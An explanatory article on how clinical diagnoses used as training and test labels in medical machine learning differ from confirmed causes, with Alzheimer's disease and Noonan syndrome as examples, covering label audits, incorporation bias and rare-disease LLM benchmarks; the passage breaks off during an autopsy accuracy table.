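# Clinical Diagnoses as Ground Truth in Medical Machine Learning: Label Quality When the Cause Is Unconfirmed

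## What a diagnostic label does and does not record

Medical machine learning uses algorithms that learn from patient data to detect, classify or predict disease. Most of these algorithms learn from scans, photographs or health records that have been labelled with an answer for each patient. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Engineers call the answers "ground truth". In medicine they are often clinical diagnoses, which are disease names that clinicians assigned from the history, an examination and routine tests, without proof of the cause. People who use the model often want to know the cause itself, such as the disease process that is damaging a patient's brain, or the gene behind a child's heart defect and short stature. A clinical diagnosis is evidence about the cause, but the strength of that evidence varies.

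### One patient at four levels

A hypothetical 54-year-old woman has had worsening memory for three years. She is admitted to hospital with a broken wrist, and her discharge summary lists "probable Alzheimer's disease" among her conditions. The hospital's coder enters the billing code for Alzheimer's disease. Her neurologist later examines her at length and agrees with the diagnosis because she meets the published criteria for the clinical syndrome (a recognisable pattern of symptoms and signs, whatever its cause). She then has an amyloid PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show one of the two protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. The scan is normal, which suggests some other disease process. A laboratory then sequences her genes and finds a rare variant in PSEN1. Some variants in this gene cause an inherited, early form of Alzheimer's disease, but the laboratory cannot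 tell whether hers is harmful.

A researcher who uses her record could label her as having Alzheimer's disease (from the code), probable Alzheimer's disease (from the neurologist's notes), some other disease (from the scan) or no known genetic cause (from the sequencing). The labels differ because they came from four procedures used to answer different questions, not because anyone was careless.

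The billing code is the label furthest from the biology. The official American rulebook, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), has separate sections for hospital stays and outpatient visits. For a hospital stay, the coder must treat a diagnosis that the discharge note calls "probable", "suspected" or "still to be ruled out" as if the doctor had established it, a rule quoted in RACmonitor's hospital documentation column *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. For an outpatient visit, a doctor who writes "probable" may not report the code for the suspected disease and must instead code symptoms, signs or test results, according to FPM's *Three things to remember when choosing a code without a diagnosis* (2019), which gives advice for family doctors. A neurologist's opinion that a patient probably has Alzheimer's can therefore produce an Alzheimer's code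 on the ward and a memory-loss code in the clinic, and neither code records that the diagnosis was only probable.

Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, add that providers use these codes for billing, not research, that the codes overlap, and that facilities can have incentives to underreport or overreport some conditions. A code establishes only that someone billed for care under that heading.

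### Probable Alzheimer's disease and Alzheimer pathology

The neurologist's label follows firmer rules, which McKhann, Knopman and colleagues (2011) set out in *The diagnosis of dementia due to Alzheimer's disease*. The doctor first establishes dementia, meaning a decline from earlier ability that interferes with work or usual activities, affects at least two areas such as memory, reasoning or language, and does not stem from delirium or a major psychiatric disorder. "Probable Alzheimer's disease dementia" also requires a gradual onset over months or years, a clear history of worsening, and a typical pattern of early deficits, most often in learning and recall. Finally, the doctor must find no strong alternative explanation, such as a stroke around the time the symptoms began or the core features of dementia with Lewy bodies, a different degenerative disease.

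A doctor can apply these criteria without direct evidence of plaques or tangles in the brain, and McKhann and colleagues call the result "fundamentally a clinical diagnosis". They say that documented further decline makes it more certain that the patient has an active disease, but not that the disease is Alzheimer's. A causative mutation in APP, PSEN1 or PSEN2 makes Alzheimer's more certain, but the common risk variant APOE ε4 is too unspecific to do so.

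Under the 2012 guidelines described in *The neuropathological diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, a pathologist examines brain tissue after death and grades the spread of amyloid deposits, the spread of tangles of the protein tau, and the density of neuritic plaques (amyloid plaques surrounded by damaged nerve-cell branches). The grades apply whether or not the person had dementia. This examination provides etiologic confirmation, meaning evidence of the cause or disease process itself.

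The clinical and pathological labels for Alzheimer's disease can disagree in both directions. *Prevalence of Biologically vs Clinically Defined Alzheimer Spectrum Entities* notes that many people who meet the pathological criteria have no symptoms or have symptoms unlike the classic memory disorder. Other disorders can also produce the same syndrome, so Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease*, hold that the clinical presentation alone is not diagnostic. Autopsy series show that the mismatch is common enough to matter for model building.

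Specialists still disagree about what "Alzheimer's disease" should mean. Jack and colleagues, writing for the Alzheimer's Association, treat an abnormal result on certain biomarkers (measurable signs of the disease process in a scan, spinal fluid or blood) as sufficient for the diagnosis, even in someone without symptoms. The International Working Group also requires compatible symptoms and would call the symptom-free person only "at risk". *From clinical judgment to biology*, which compares the two positions, finds the Working Group's more prudent for clinical practice. The choice matters little for patients with typical dementia and a positive biomarker, who have Alzheimer's disease under either definition, but it matters a lot for a dataset that includes healthy volunteers, because a volunteer with an abnormal scan is a case only under the first definition.

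### Noonan syndrome and PTPN11

For inherited syndromes, users often want the label to identify a gene. Noonan syndrome is a developmental condition with a characteristic face, short stature and, often, a heart defect. It has no consensus clinical criteria, according to *Noonan Syndrome*, an entry in GeneReviews, an online reference work on genetic diseases. Some doctors use a scoring system. In the version in *Clinical and Genetic Characterization of Noonan Syndrome in a Romanian Cohort*, a typical face plus one other major feature is enough for a diagnosis, while a suggestive face needs more support.

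The diagnosis depends heavily on facial features, which change with age. They are most striking in young and middle childhood and most subtle in adults, so the same person might receive the diagnosis at six but not at forty. GeneReviews also notes that many clinicians used to require a heart anomaly before making the diagnosis, so an old label may not mean quite the same thing as a recent one.

Molecular confirmation is a laboratory finding of a pathogenic (disease-causing) genetic variant that accounts for the patient's condition. The GeneReviews criteria for Noonan syndrome are suggestive clinical findings and a pathogenic variant in one of the known genes. PTPN11 is the most frequently involved of these genes, and there are a dozen others. Variants in different genes can cause the same clinical disease, which geneticists call locus heterogeneity. Bardet-Biedl syndrome is a more extreme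 example, with more than two dozen genes.

Variants in a single gene can also lead to more than one diagnosis. PTPN11 variants cause both Noonan syndrome and Noonan syndrome with multiple lentigines, which is a separate diagnosis. Biesecker, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *A dyadic approach to the delineation of diagnostic entities in clinical genomics*, conclude that a gene and a clinical description are each incomplete alone, and propose names that combine the two. *Curating genomic disease-gene relationships with Gene2Phenotype (G2P)*, which describes a database that follows this scheme, gives "PTPN11-related Noonan syndrome" as an example. A dataset that records only "Noonan syndrome" omits the gene.

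Some patients who appear to have a genetic disease have no variant that causes it. They may have a phenocopy, a condition that resembles the disease but has another cause. For example, a child whose mother drank alcohol during pregnancy can resemble a child with Noonan syndrome. Other patients have a variant of uncertain significance, which means the evidence does not settle whether it causes disease. The PSEN1 finding in the woman with memory loss is one example. According to GeneReviews, such a variant can neither confirm the diagnosis nor rule it out.

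### Checking a label against a reference standard

Researchers measure a label's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, the method whose result they treat as correct. Autopsy is the usual reference standard for a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who receive the label. If 60 of 100 patients have Alzheimer pathology at autopsy and doctors had diagnosed 48 of those 60, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who do not receive the label. If doctors had not diagnosed Alzheimer's in 30 of the other 40 patients, specificity is 75%.

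Someone who downloads a dataset sees only the labels, and needs the reverse quantity. The positive predictive value is the share of people with the label who truly have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people without the label who truly do not. Both depend on how common the disease is in the group. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, the positive predictive value is

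*Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

The invented figures below keep the doctors' skill constant and change only the prevalence.

| | Memory clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| With Alzheimer pathology | 60 | 20 |
| Correctly diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 48 | 16 |
| Wrongly diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 10 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 48/58 = 83% | 16/36 = 44% |
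| Negative predictive value | 30/42 = 71% | 60/64 = 94% |

About one in six positive labels from the clinic is wrong, compared with more than half of those from general practice, even though doctors in both settings have the same sensitivity and specificity. A developer who pools the two sources mixes positive labels with very different error rates.

### Three kinds of error

Label noise is disagreement between the recorded label and the true state that the model should predict. If the target is the disease process, an Alzheimer's label is noise when the patient's brain shows only Lewy body disease. Whether a label is noisy depends on the target, so "Noonan syndrome" can be an accurate label for a model that predicts the syndrome but a poor one for a model that predicts the gene involved. The term "label noise" tends to cover three different faults, which need different fixes.

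Sometimes the clinician chose the wrong disease, as with the patient who had Lewy body disease. Only confirming the cause will expose the mistake, because anyone who rereads the notes will find the same wrong conclusion there.

In other cases, the diagnosis is correct but does not identify the cause. A child correctly diagnosed with Noonan syndrome may have a variant in PTPN11 or in another gene. If a developer records PTPN11 as the cause for every such child because it is the most common one, some of those labels will be wrong. Better clinical examination cannot fully correct these errors, but a genetic test can if it finds the variant.

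A sound diagnosis can also be recorded incorrectly. A coder may pick a neighbouring code, or a text-reading program may take "no sign of Alzheimer's disease" as a positive mention. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists data-entry mistakes and automatic label extraction among the sources of noise, along with the inherent difficulty of some diagnoses. Reviewing the original notes helps with these recording errors. The American inpatient rule on "probable" diagnoses causes a similar loss of information, even when the coder follows it exactly.

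These errors may be more common in some groups of patients than in others. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) than men, which can delay their care. Chen and colleagues warn that labels drawn from clinical notes may then be skewed by sex. Such noise is called feature-dependent because its rate varies with patient characteristics, even among patients in the same true class.

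### Noise in training and noise in testing

Wrong labels in the training set make a model worse. If the errors are few and random, a model trained on a large dataset can still find the main pattern, though less precisely. Systematic errors do more harm. If the clinicians at one hospital regularly diagnose Alzheimer's disease in older patients who have Lewy body disease, a model trained on their records will learn to make the same mistake, and adding more records from that hospital will reinforce it.

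Wrong labels in the test set distort a model's score without changing the model itself. Suppose 15 of 100 test patients have the wrong diagnosis on record. A model that identified every patient's true disease would score 85%, while a model that matched every recorded diagnosis, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. A developer who chose the higher score would therefore pick the less accurate model. Adding test patients with the same rate of wrong labels would reduce random variation in the scores but would not correct this distortion.

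The two problems make each other worse when training and test labels come from the same clinic, because the model learns the clinic's diagnostic errors and is then scored as correct for repeating them. Wei and colleagues review some studies that train models on noisy labels but test them on verified ones, and others that use the same dataset for both. Without verified test labels, a developer is unlikely to notice that the model has learned the clinicians' mistakes.

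### Confirmation can also be wrong or incomplete

Confirmation is a matter of degree. Jack and colleagues recommend that a diagnostic biomarker reach at least 90% accuracy against autopsy or an approved surrogate, so up to one result in ten may be wrong. A blood test may qualify by agreeing with amyloid PET, which researchers had already checked against autopsy, so the blood test may be validated against brain tissue only indirectly. Scans and fluid tests also miss early or mild disease that a pathologist would find, and poor kidney function can alter some blood results.

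A correct test result may still explain only part of the illness. Older patients often have more than one brain disease, and Jack and colleagues concede that nobody can know with certainty how much of a given patient's impairment comes from Alzheimer's disease. Similarly, *Phenotypic spectrum of dual diagnoses in developmental disorders* (Ridsdale, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) describes patients with two genetic conditions, for whom one confirmed gene may account for only some of the features. Some people who meet the clinical criteria for Noonan syndrome have no variant that current testing can identify, so a negative genetic test does not refute the clinical diagnosis. Laboratories also reclassify variants as evidence accumulates.

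### When the clinical label is the right target

For some purposes, the cause doesn't matter. A model that predicts how many people will need dementia care next year should predict the syndrome, since the syndrome creates the need. Jack and colleagues say that a drug trial requires proof of Alzheimer biology if the treatment is aimed at a biological target, but may not if the treatment is purely symptomatic.

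In Noonan syndrome, too, only some care decisions depend on the causal gene. Doctors usually treat the heart defects as they would in any other patient, and they can consider growth hormone for short stature whichever gene is responsible. But for young children with pathogenic variants in PTPN11 or KRAS, GeneReviews advises doctors to consider leukaemia surveillance, with a physical examination that includes spleen size and a blood count every three to six months until the age of five. A model that helps choose which children need these checks has to predict the gene.

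## Choosing the prediction target and tracing where labels came from

Developers can choose any prediction target as they would for the leukaemia checks in Noonan syndrome. They start from the decision, ask what fact would settle it, and then look for labels that record that fact, rather than starting from whatever diagnosis column a dataset has and looking for a use afterwards.

### Three possible targets

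The first possible target is the expert's conclusion, which suits a model that takes over or checks work experts already do. At the British Columbia Cancer Registry, staff sort about 90,000 pathology reports a year into 19 tumour groups so that each report reaches the right specialist. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that now does much of this sorting. The system only needs to match the staff's judgement, so the staff's answer is the correct label. Where experts often disagree, a panel's answer is a better label than one person's.

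The disease process is the right target when a treatment acts on it. A clinic looking for patients who might benefit from a drug that removes amyloid needs to know who has amyloid in the brain, so the label must come from an amyloid scan, a validated fluid test or an autopsy. A model trained on neurologists' diagnoses would predict who would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and some of those people would have no amyloid for the drug to remove.

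A model should predict the gene when its users want to choose a genetic test, rank the variants in a patient's sequencing data or plan care that depends on the gene. Each training label then needs molecular confirmation. Eye2Gene, a model that predicts genes from retinal scans, uses such labels. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that genes are arguably harder to predict than diseases, because the two do not match one to one. Variants in LMNA, for instance, cause 11 distinct diseases. According to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, 70–80% of rare diseases have a genetic cause, so a gene is the wrong target for the rest.

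Developers who cannot get the labels they want may still be able to use the ones they have, provided they describe the model's output accurately. For example, a model trained on geneticists' opinions estimates the probability that a geneticist would diagnose Noonan syndrome. Users should not read this as the probability that the patient has a PTPN11 variant.

### What to record for each label

Label provenance is the record of who assigned a label, when, from what evidence and by which criteria. An audit fills in that record for every label. In a very large dataset, auditors can start with a random sample to learn how much is missing. Six items are worth recording:

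- The assigner: a coder, a family doctor, a specialist, a panel or a text-reading program.
- The date. Criteria change, and so do laboratories' opinions about variants.
- The criteria, including the version and any threshold.
- The tests that the assigner had seen, with their results.
- For a genetic label, the exact variant, its classification, and the laboratory that reported it.
- Whether the assigner saw the same photograph, scan or text that the model will receive.

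Reporting standards for diagnostic studies already include some of this for the study as a whole, but an audit needs it for each patient because labels in the same dataset can differ greatly in quality.

The auditor then grades each label. The scheme below is one workable version, not a published standard, and a project might add steps, such as one for a family doctor's diagnosis.

| Grade | Evidence for the label | Target it can serve |
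|---|---|---|
| 1 | A billing code or a mention in a note, with no known diagnostician | None of the three without further checks |
| 2 | One specialist's diagnosis | The expert's conclusion |
| 3 | A panel's diagnosis by stated criteria | The expert's conclusion |
| 4B | A biomarker specific to the disease | The disease process |
| 4P | Pathology | The disease process |
| 4G | A pathogenic variant that accounts for the condition | The gene |

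The letters matter because the top grades are not interchangeable. An autopsy that shows Alzheimer pathology does not show whether the patient had a PSEN1 variant. A test may also answer only part of the question. A normal amyloid scan makes Alzheimer's disease unlikely but does not identify the disease the patient has, so it supports only the label "not Alzheimer's".

Auditors should give each label the highest grade that the available documents support, and should keep earlier labels instead of overwriting them. A research team needs both the original diagnosis and the later confirmed one to measure how often the clinicians were right.

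### Five invented records

| | Label in the dataset | Assigner, date and criteria | Tests and variant | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alzheimer's disease | Hospital coder, 2018, from a discharge summary | None on file | 1 |
| B | Probable Alzheimer's disease | Panel of three, 2014, using the 2011 criteria | Memory tests and MRI | 3 |
| C | Probable Alzheimer's disease | One neurologist, 2015, using the 2011 criteria | Autopsy, 2021: Lewy body disease, hardly any plaques or tangles | 4P, for Lewy body disease |
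| D | Noonan syndrome, "PTPN11 confirmed" | One geneticist, 2012, using a scoring system | No variant and no laboratory report | 2 |
| E | Noonan syndrome | One geneticist, 2021, using a scoring system | KRAS variant that a named laboratory classified as pathogenic in 2021 | 4G, for KRAS |

Record C now has two labels, each correct for a different model. A model that imitates neurologists should be trained on "probable Alzheimer's disease", the neurologist's diagnosis, while a model of the disease process should be trained on "Lewy body disease".

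Record D lacks the laboratory report, although it looks like the best genetic record in the spreadsheet. Without the variant, nobody can check whether the laboratory called it pathogenic or uncertain, or even whether the result belonged to this patient or a relative. The record stays at grade 2 unless the clinic or the laboratory can supply the report. Record E has the opposite problem, because the case is well documented but its label column gives only the syndrome. A developer who assumed the gene was PTPN11 would mislabel it.

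Four of the five records could train a model of expert opinion. Only C could train a model of the disease process in dementia, and only E could train a gene model. If a dataset of 5,000 records had the same proportions, a gene model would have 1,000 usable cases, spread over a dozen or more genes. Upgrading a record sometimes takes only a phone call, as with D. Upgrading B would take a scan or a fluid test, if the patient is still alive.

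### Auditing real datasets

The GestaltMatcher Database, a collection of medical images of people with rare genetic disorders, records nearly everything an auditor would want. Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues counted 10,980 portraits of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders in it (*GestaltMatcher Database*, 2024). An entry gives the molecularly confirmed diagnosis, the disease-causing variant in standard notation, the test method and the zygosity (whether one or both copies of the gene carry the variant). For cases from the literature, the curators also collected the original publication's identifiers, so an auditor can find it. Most entries should therefore reach grade 4G.

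The fields that Lesmann and colleagues list do not include the laboratory that classified the variant or the date it did so, and either could matter if opinion about the variant has since changed. Clinicians also began to share unsolved cases as the project grew, so a developer who wants only patients with a confirmed gene should filter on the variant field.

Studies of DeepGestalt are harder to audit. This neural network suggests syndromes from a portrait photograph, and doctors use it through an app called Face2Gene. *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)* (Pantel, Hajjir et al., 2020) tested it on 323 patients, 19 for each of 17 syndromes. The recorded syndrome was among its first ten suggestions for 91% of them. The study accepted patients if the source reported either a clinical or a molecular diagnosis, so the set mixes grade 2 with grade 4G. The published data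 file gives each person's diagnosis, age, sex and ethnicity, which is not enough to score the two groups separately. The mixture probably matters little for a condition with unmistakable features, such as Apert syndrome, but it could matter more for Noonan syndrome, which was also in the test and has no consensus clinical criteria.

A larger follow-up, *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (Reiter, Pantel and colleagues, 2024), used 4,796 images, including 323 controls, and again accepted diagnoses that doctors had established "either clinically or molecularly". Most of the images (3,654) came from the GestaltMatcher Database, and researchers could in principle trace these to a variant and score them separately. Another 496 came from the London Medical Database, for which the study had no information on sex or ethnicity.

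In dementia research, a label's grade can depend on where the patient was seen. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools data from yearly visits to 34 past and present American research centers. *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and their medication use* (Gaugler, Ascher-Svanum and colleagues, 2013) reports that some centers rely on a single physician and others on a consensus panel, though all generally follow standard criteria. "Probable Alzheimer's disease" is therefore a grade 2 label at one center and a grade 3 label at another, and an auditor needs each center's protocol to tell them apart. The date of diagnosis may also be missing, because some participants could have been diagnosed before they joined and the database did not record when.

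Autopsies raise part of the NACC data to grade 4P. Between 2005 and 2010, 1,198 participants had at least one standard visit, died and had autopsy results. Even these labels depend on a threshold, so the audit should record it. Gaugler and colleagues accepted a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as correct only if neuritic plaques were at least moderately dense and tau tangles had reached at least the third of six stages of spread. They counted 88 people as misdiagnosed by this rule, but the pathologist's primary diagnosis for 17 of them was still Alzheimer's disease. With a more lenient threshold, those 17 could have counted as correctly diagnosed.

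An audit can also find labels that are correct for the patient but wrong for the report they are attached to. The British Columbia registry had 16,000 labelled pathology reports for training, but its staff had assigned the labels to patients, not to individual reports. If a man with prostate cancer had also had a skin biopsy, the skin report was labelled "prostate" too. Gondara and colleagues checked 200 random reports by hand and estimated that 10–15% of the training labels were wrong for this reason. With a sample of 200, this estimate is rough; 25 wrong labels, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 18%. The team accepted these errors in the training data, but for testing, registrars individually labelled 2,058 other reports, on which the model reached a precision and recall of 0.94.

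### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the test under study is part of the evidence for the reference standard. In machine learning, this happens when a clinician uses a face or a scan to make a diagnosis, and a developer then gives the same face or scan to a model that has to predict that diagnosis. If the image misleads the clinician and the model in the same way, the evaluation counts their shared mistake as a correct prediction.

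Suppose that 200 children have definitive genetic results, and that 100 of them have a certain syndrome. A face model flags 80 of the affected children and 30 of the unaffected ones. It is right about 150 children, or 75%. Now suppose that the genetic results are unavailable and the labels come from a geneticist who looks at the children's faces. Half of the faces that mislead the model also mislead her. She labels 10 of the 20 children whom the model missed as unaffected, labels 15 of the 30 whom it wrongly flagged as affected, and is right about everyone else. The same model now appears to do much better:

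| | Scored against genetic results | Scored against the geneticist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 95/105 = 90% |
| Specificity | 70/100 = 70% | 80/95 = 84% |
| Accuracy | 150/200 = 75% | 175/200 = 88% |

The bias can enter through the controls as well as the patients. In the 2020 test of DeepGestalt, Pantel and colleagues labelled a person "healthy" if nobody had reported a syndrome and physicians in medical genetics saw nothing in the face that suggested one. This rule excluded unaffected people with unusual faces, whom a face model is most likely to flag by mistake. A classifier the team built on DeepGestalt's output correctly recognised 86% of the controls. That figure applies to faces that specialists had already judged unremarkable, whereas a genetics clinic sees many patients because someone thought they looked unusual. Reiter and colleagues reused the same 323 controls.

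Confirmation from a different kind of evidence removes much of the problem. A sequencing laboratory examines DNA rather than faces, although it may count matching clinical features as evidence when it classifies a variant. Where independent confirmation is impossible, developers can still measure how far the labels depend on the input. Clinicians who submit a case to the GestaltMatcher Database score the image as supportive (1), important (2) or key (3) in establishing the clinical diagnosis, so developers can report accuracy separately for each score. A model that succeeds only on images scored 3 may be of little use to experienced clinicians, who would probably have recognised those patients anyway.

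A model can safely use the same evidence as the expert when its target is the expert's conclusion. The British Columbia model is given the same pathology reports that the registrars read, as it should be, because its task is to reproduce their answers from that material.

### Answer keys for language models

Researchers now test large language models on rare diseases by giving them a description of a patient and asking for a ranked list of diagnoses. The answer key is a set of labels, so the same audit applies. Most answer keys come from published case reports, structured case files or hospital records.

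Structured case files have the best provenance of the three. A phenopacket is a standard computer-readable file that lists one patient's signs, symptoms, test findings and diagnosis. Reese and colleagues used 5,213 phenopackets, which curators had drawn from 726 publications and clinicians had checked. All were solved cases, meaning the source reported an accepted genetic cause, and they covered 378 diseases associated with 336 genes. Exomiser, a program that ranks diseases by comparing the patient's features with known profiles, put the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, against 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the comparison, so the ranking may no longer hold. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors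 with that study, tested language models on 4,917 cases in ten languages. Translating a case tests the model more widely but adds no evidence about the diagnosis.

A case with a good label can still be unrealistic. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) argues that phenopackets and similar collections are mostly retrospective and lack the gaps and noise of a diagnosis in progress. Curators work from articles whose authors already knew the diagnosis and could choose which findings to mention.

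RareArena, the largest of the new benchmarks, tries to deal with this by splitting the task. Chen and colleagues (2026) collected published case reports automatically and made two sets from them. In the screening set, with 49,760 cases, the model must recognise the disease before any confirmatory test. In the confirmation set, with 22,901 cases, it receives complete information. GPT-4o named the correct disease first in 33.1% of screening cases and 64.2% of confirmation cases. The two sets contain different numbers of cases and diseases, so the test results may not explain the whole gap. The screening figure is still the relevant one for claims that a model can suggest a diagnosis before testing. RareArena also includes diseases that are not inherited, for which no gene could confirm the answer.

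Hospital records describe more realistic patients, but their labels are weaker. Some benchmarks take the answer from billing codes, but more than half of the entries in Orphanet, a reference catalogue of rare diseases, have no directly matching billing code. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the text of hospital notes. They sampled 1,000 patients, found mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223, and kept the 145 for whom at least three of four medical students agreed on a mention. The students decided whether the note described a genuine rare disease in that patient, but did not re-examine the diagnosis. Their check can therefore catch recording errors but not a doctor's mistake, so the labels belong at grade 1 unless the notes supply more evidence.

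The same study took patients' symptoms and diagnosis labels from the same notes. By the time a doctor writes a discharge summary, the diagnosis may have shaped which findings were looked for and written down. The team removed terms that counted as both a symptom and a rare disease, but this cannot undo the doctor's selection of findings. Despite this possible advantage, the best of the five open models tested found the disease within ten guesses for only 35% of patients. The notes yielded an average of 128 symptoms and findings per patient, many of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease.

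DeepRare, a diagnostic system that combines a language model with search tools and medical databases, scored very differently on cases from different sources. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, tested it on 6,563 cases from nine datasets. It ranked the correct disease first for 78% of 40 cases from research papers, but for only 29% of 1,875 cases from an American hospital. The team considers published cases easier because they tend to be typical and well documented. Poorer labels may also lower the hospital score.

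Zhao and colleagues had exome data (the sequence of the protein-coding parts of the genes) and diagnoses validated by genetic testing for 330 patients from two Chinese hospitals, about 5% of the total. More patients probably had a confirmed gene, because another of the datasets comes from a large sequencing study of developmental disorders. Adding the exome data raised the share of correct first answers from 39.9% to 69.1% at one hospital and from 33.3% to 63.6% at the other. This is a fair test of a tool that helps laboratories read exomes. But the reference diagnoses also rest on genetic testing, so a high score mainly shows agreement with the laboratory's reading, and the 330 exclude patients whose cause the laboratory missed.

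Some answer keys include diagnoses that are only hypotheses. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients who remain without a diagnosis after extensive evaluation. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested a system called CaBot on 72 of its applicants. The network's clinical or research evaluation had produced a diagnosis for 26 of them, but for the other 46, reviewers had only suggested one from the medical records. A score pooled across all 72 would treat agreement with a suggestion as equal to agreement with an established diagnosis. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) set models the stricter task of identifying the final diagnosis.

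At the other extreme, a benchmark can avoid uncertain diagnoses by using no real patients. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRareBench*, built 2,365 cases from disease profiles in reference databases. They took two to four features from each profile, replaced nearly all of them with vaguer terms, and asked models to pick the disease from a fixed list. Each label is correct because the case was built from that disease's profile. A high score shows that a model can connect a disease with its textbook description, which real patients may not match.

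| Benchmark | Cases | Evidence for the answer | How answers are matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 5,213 | Solved cases; diseases associated with 336 genes | A program maps them to a catalogue of diseases |
| Chen and colleagues (RareArena) | 49,760 and 22,901 | Published diagnoses, some of non-genetic diseases | By disease |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6,563 | Mixed; genetic testing for the 330 with exomes | GPT-4o judges |
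| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | 145 | Mentions in hospital notes | By disease |
| *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* | 72 | 26 diagnoses from evaluation, 46 suggestions from records | A genetic counselor judges |
| Guo and colleagues | 2,365 | Disease profiles, no patients | Position in a fixed list |

### How matching changes the target

A language model answers in free text, so someone has to decide whether its answer names the same disease as the label. For example, "Riley-Day syndrome" and "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III" are the same disease. Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier studies of language models on diagnostic challenges, and 34 of them relied on people to make these decisions. In one of those studies, two scorers gave the same score to only 66% of 80 cases. Using GPT-4o as the judge, as in the DeepRare tests, is faster,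 but the judge's errors then become part of the score.

Reese and colleagues automated the step with Mondo, a catalogue that arranges diseases from general to specific. Their program accepts an exact match, an equivalent name, or a more general name slightly above the correct disease in the catalogue. If the patient has geleophysic dysplasia 2, "geleophysic dysplasia" counts as correct. The team chose this rule because the models received no genetic information and could hardly be expected to tell the subtypes apart. The rule is sensible for the question they asked, but it means the score measures whether a model can name the clinical disease, even though the patients' diagnoses are genetic. A model that answered "geleophysic dysplasia" for every patient with any of the three subtypes would score 100% on those patients without identifying any of their subtypes.

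*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) ran Exomiser on phenopackets, again without sequencing data, but used a stricter matching rule that counted an answer as correct only if the patient's causal gene came first. Exomiser succeeded in 21.2% of cases of less rare diseases and 13.3% of cases of ultra-rare ones. Both figures are well below the 35.5% that Reese and colleagues found for diseases, but the program versions and case groupings also differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the matching rule alone. The paper calls its gene-level scores "not directly comparable" with disease-level ones.

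DeepRare's errors suggest why the gene is harder to predict. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from its first five answers. In 77 of them, the system had found the right clinical category but could not separate similar-looking conditions with different molecular causes. For example, it often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. A looser matching rule might have hidden some of these errors and misled a user who wanted the gene.

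*Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the gene as the prediction target. The study collected 276 people with established diagnoses involving 165 genes and removed passages about genetic findings from the case descriptions. A program then searched each model's list for the official gene symbol or a recognised older name. The team checked the program by hand on 250 random experiments and found no mistakes. Using gene symbols avoids most disputes over what counts as a match. The best model, GPT-4, listed the right gene among its first 50 guesses for only 17.0% of people. GPT-4 is now old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models, but the design is still a good template for a gene-level test.

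The length of the candidate list also matters. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* had models rank lists of 5, 25 or 50 candidate genes for patients from three rare-disease collections, rather than name the gene without a list. If the list contains one causal gene, a random ranking puts it first 20% of the time with 5 candidates and 2% of the time with 50.

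## Measuring how often clinical diagnoses match the confirmed cause

An audit shows what evidence a label was based on, but not how often such labels are wrong. Measuring that requires confirming the cause in patients who already have a clinical diagnosis and counting the disagreements. Dementia has some of the best data because brain banks can compare autopsy findings with the diagnoses that donors received in life.

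### The Munich brain bank

Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, compared hospital diagnoses with autopsy findings for 455 people with neurodegenerative diseases, which progressively destroy nerve cells. The diagnoses came from routine German hospital records, and two senior neuropathologists agreed on the findings for each brain.

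Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 136 of the 455 people. The pathologists found it in 132, and the two groups shared 102 people.

| | Alzheimer's at autopsy | Another disease at autopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's | 102 | 34 | 136 |
| Doctors diagnosed something else | 30 | 289 | 319 |
| Total | 132 | 323 | 455 |

Sensitivity is 102/132, or 77.3%, and specificity is 289/323, or 89.5%. The positive predictive value is 102/136, or 75%, so a quarter of the Alzheimer's labels were wrong. Lewy body disease was the most common finding among the 34 mislabeled people. The negative predictive value is 289/319, or 90.6%.

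The results of this calculation vary widely by disease. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets below show how far chance alone could have moved each figure.

| Disease at autopsy | Brains | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | 22 | 100% (85–100%) | 99.8% | 95.7% |
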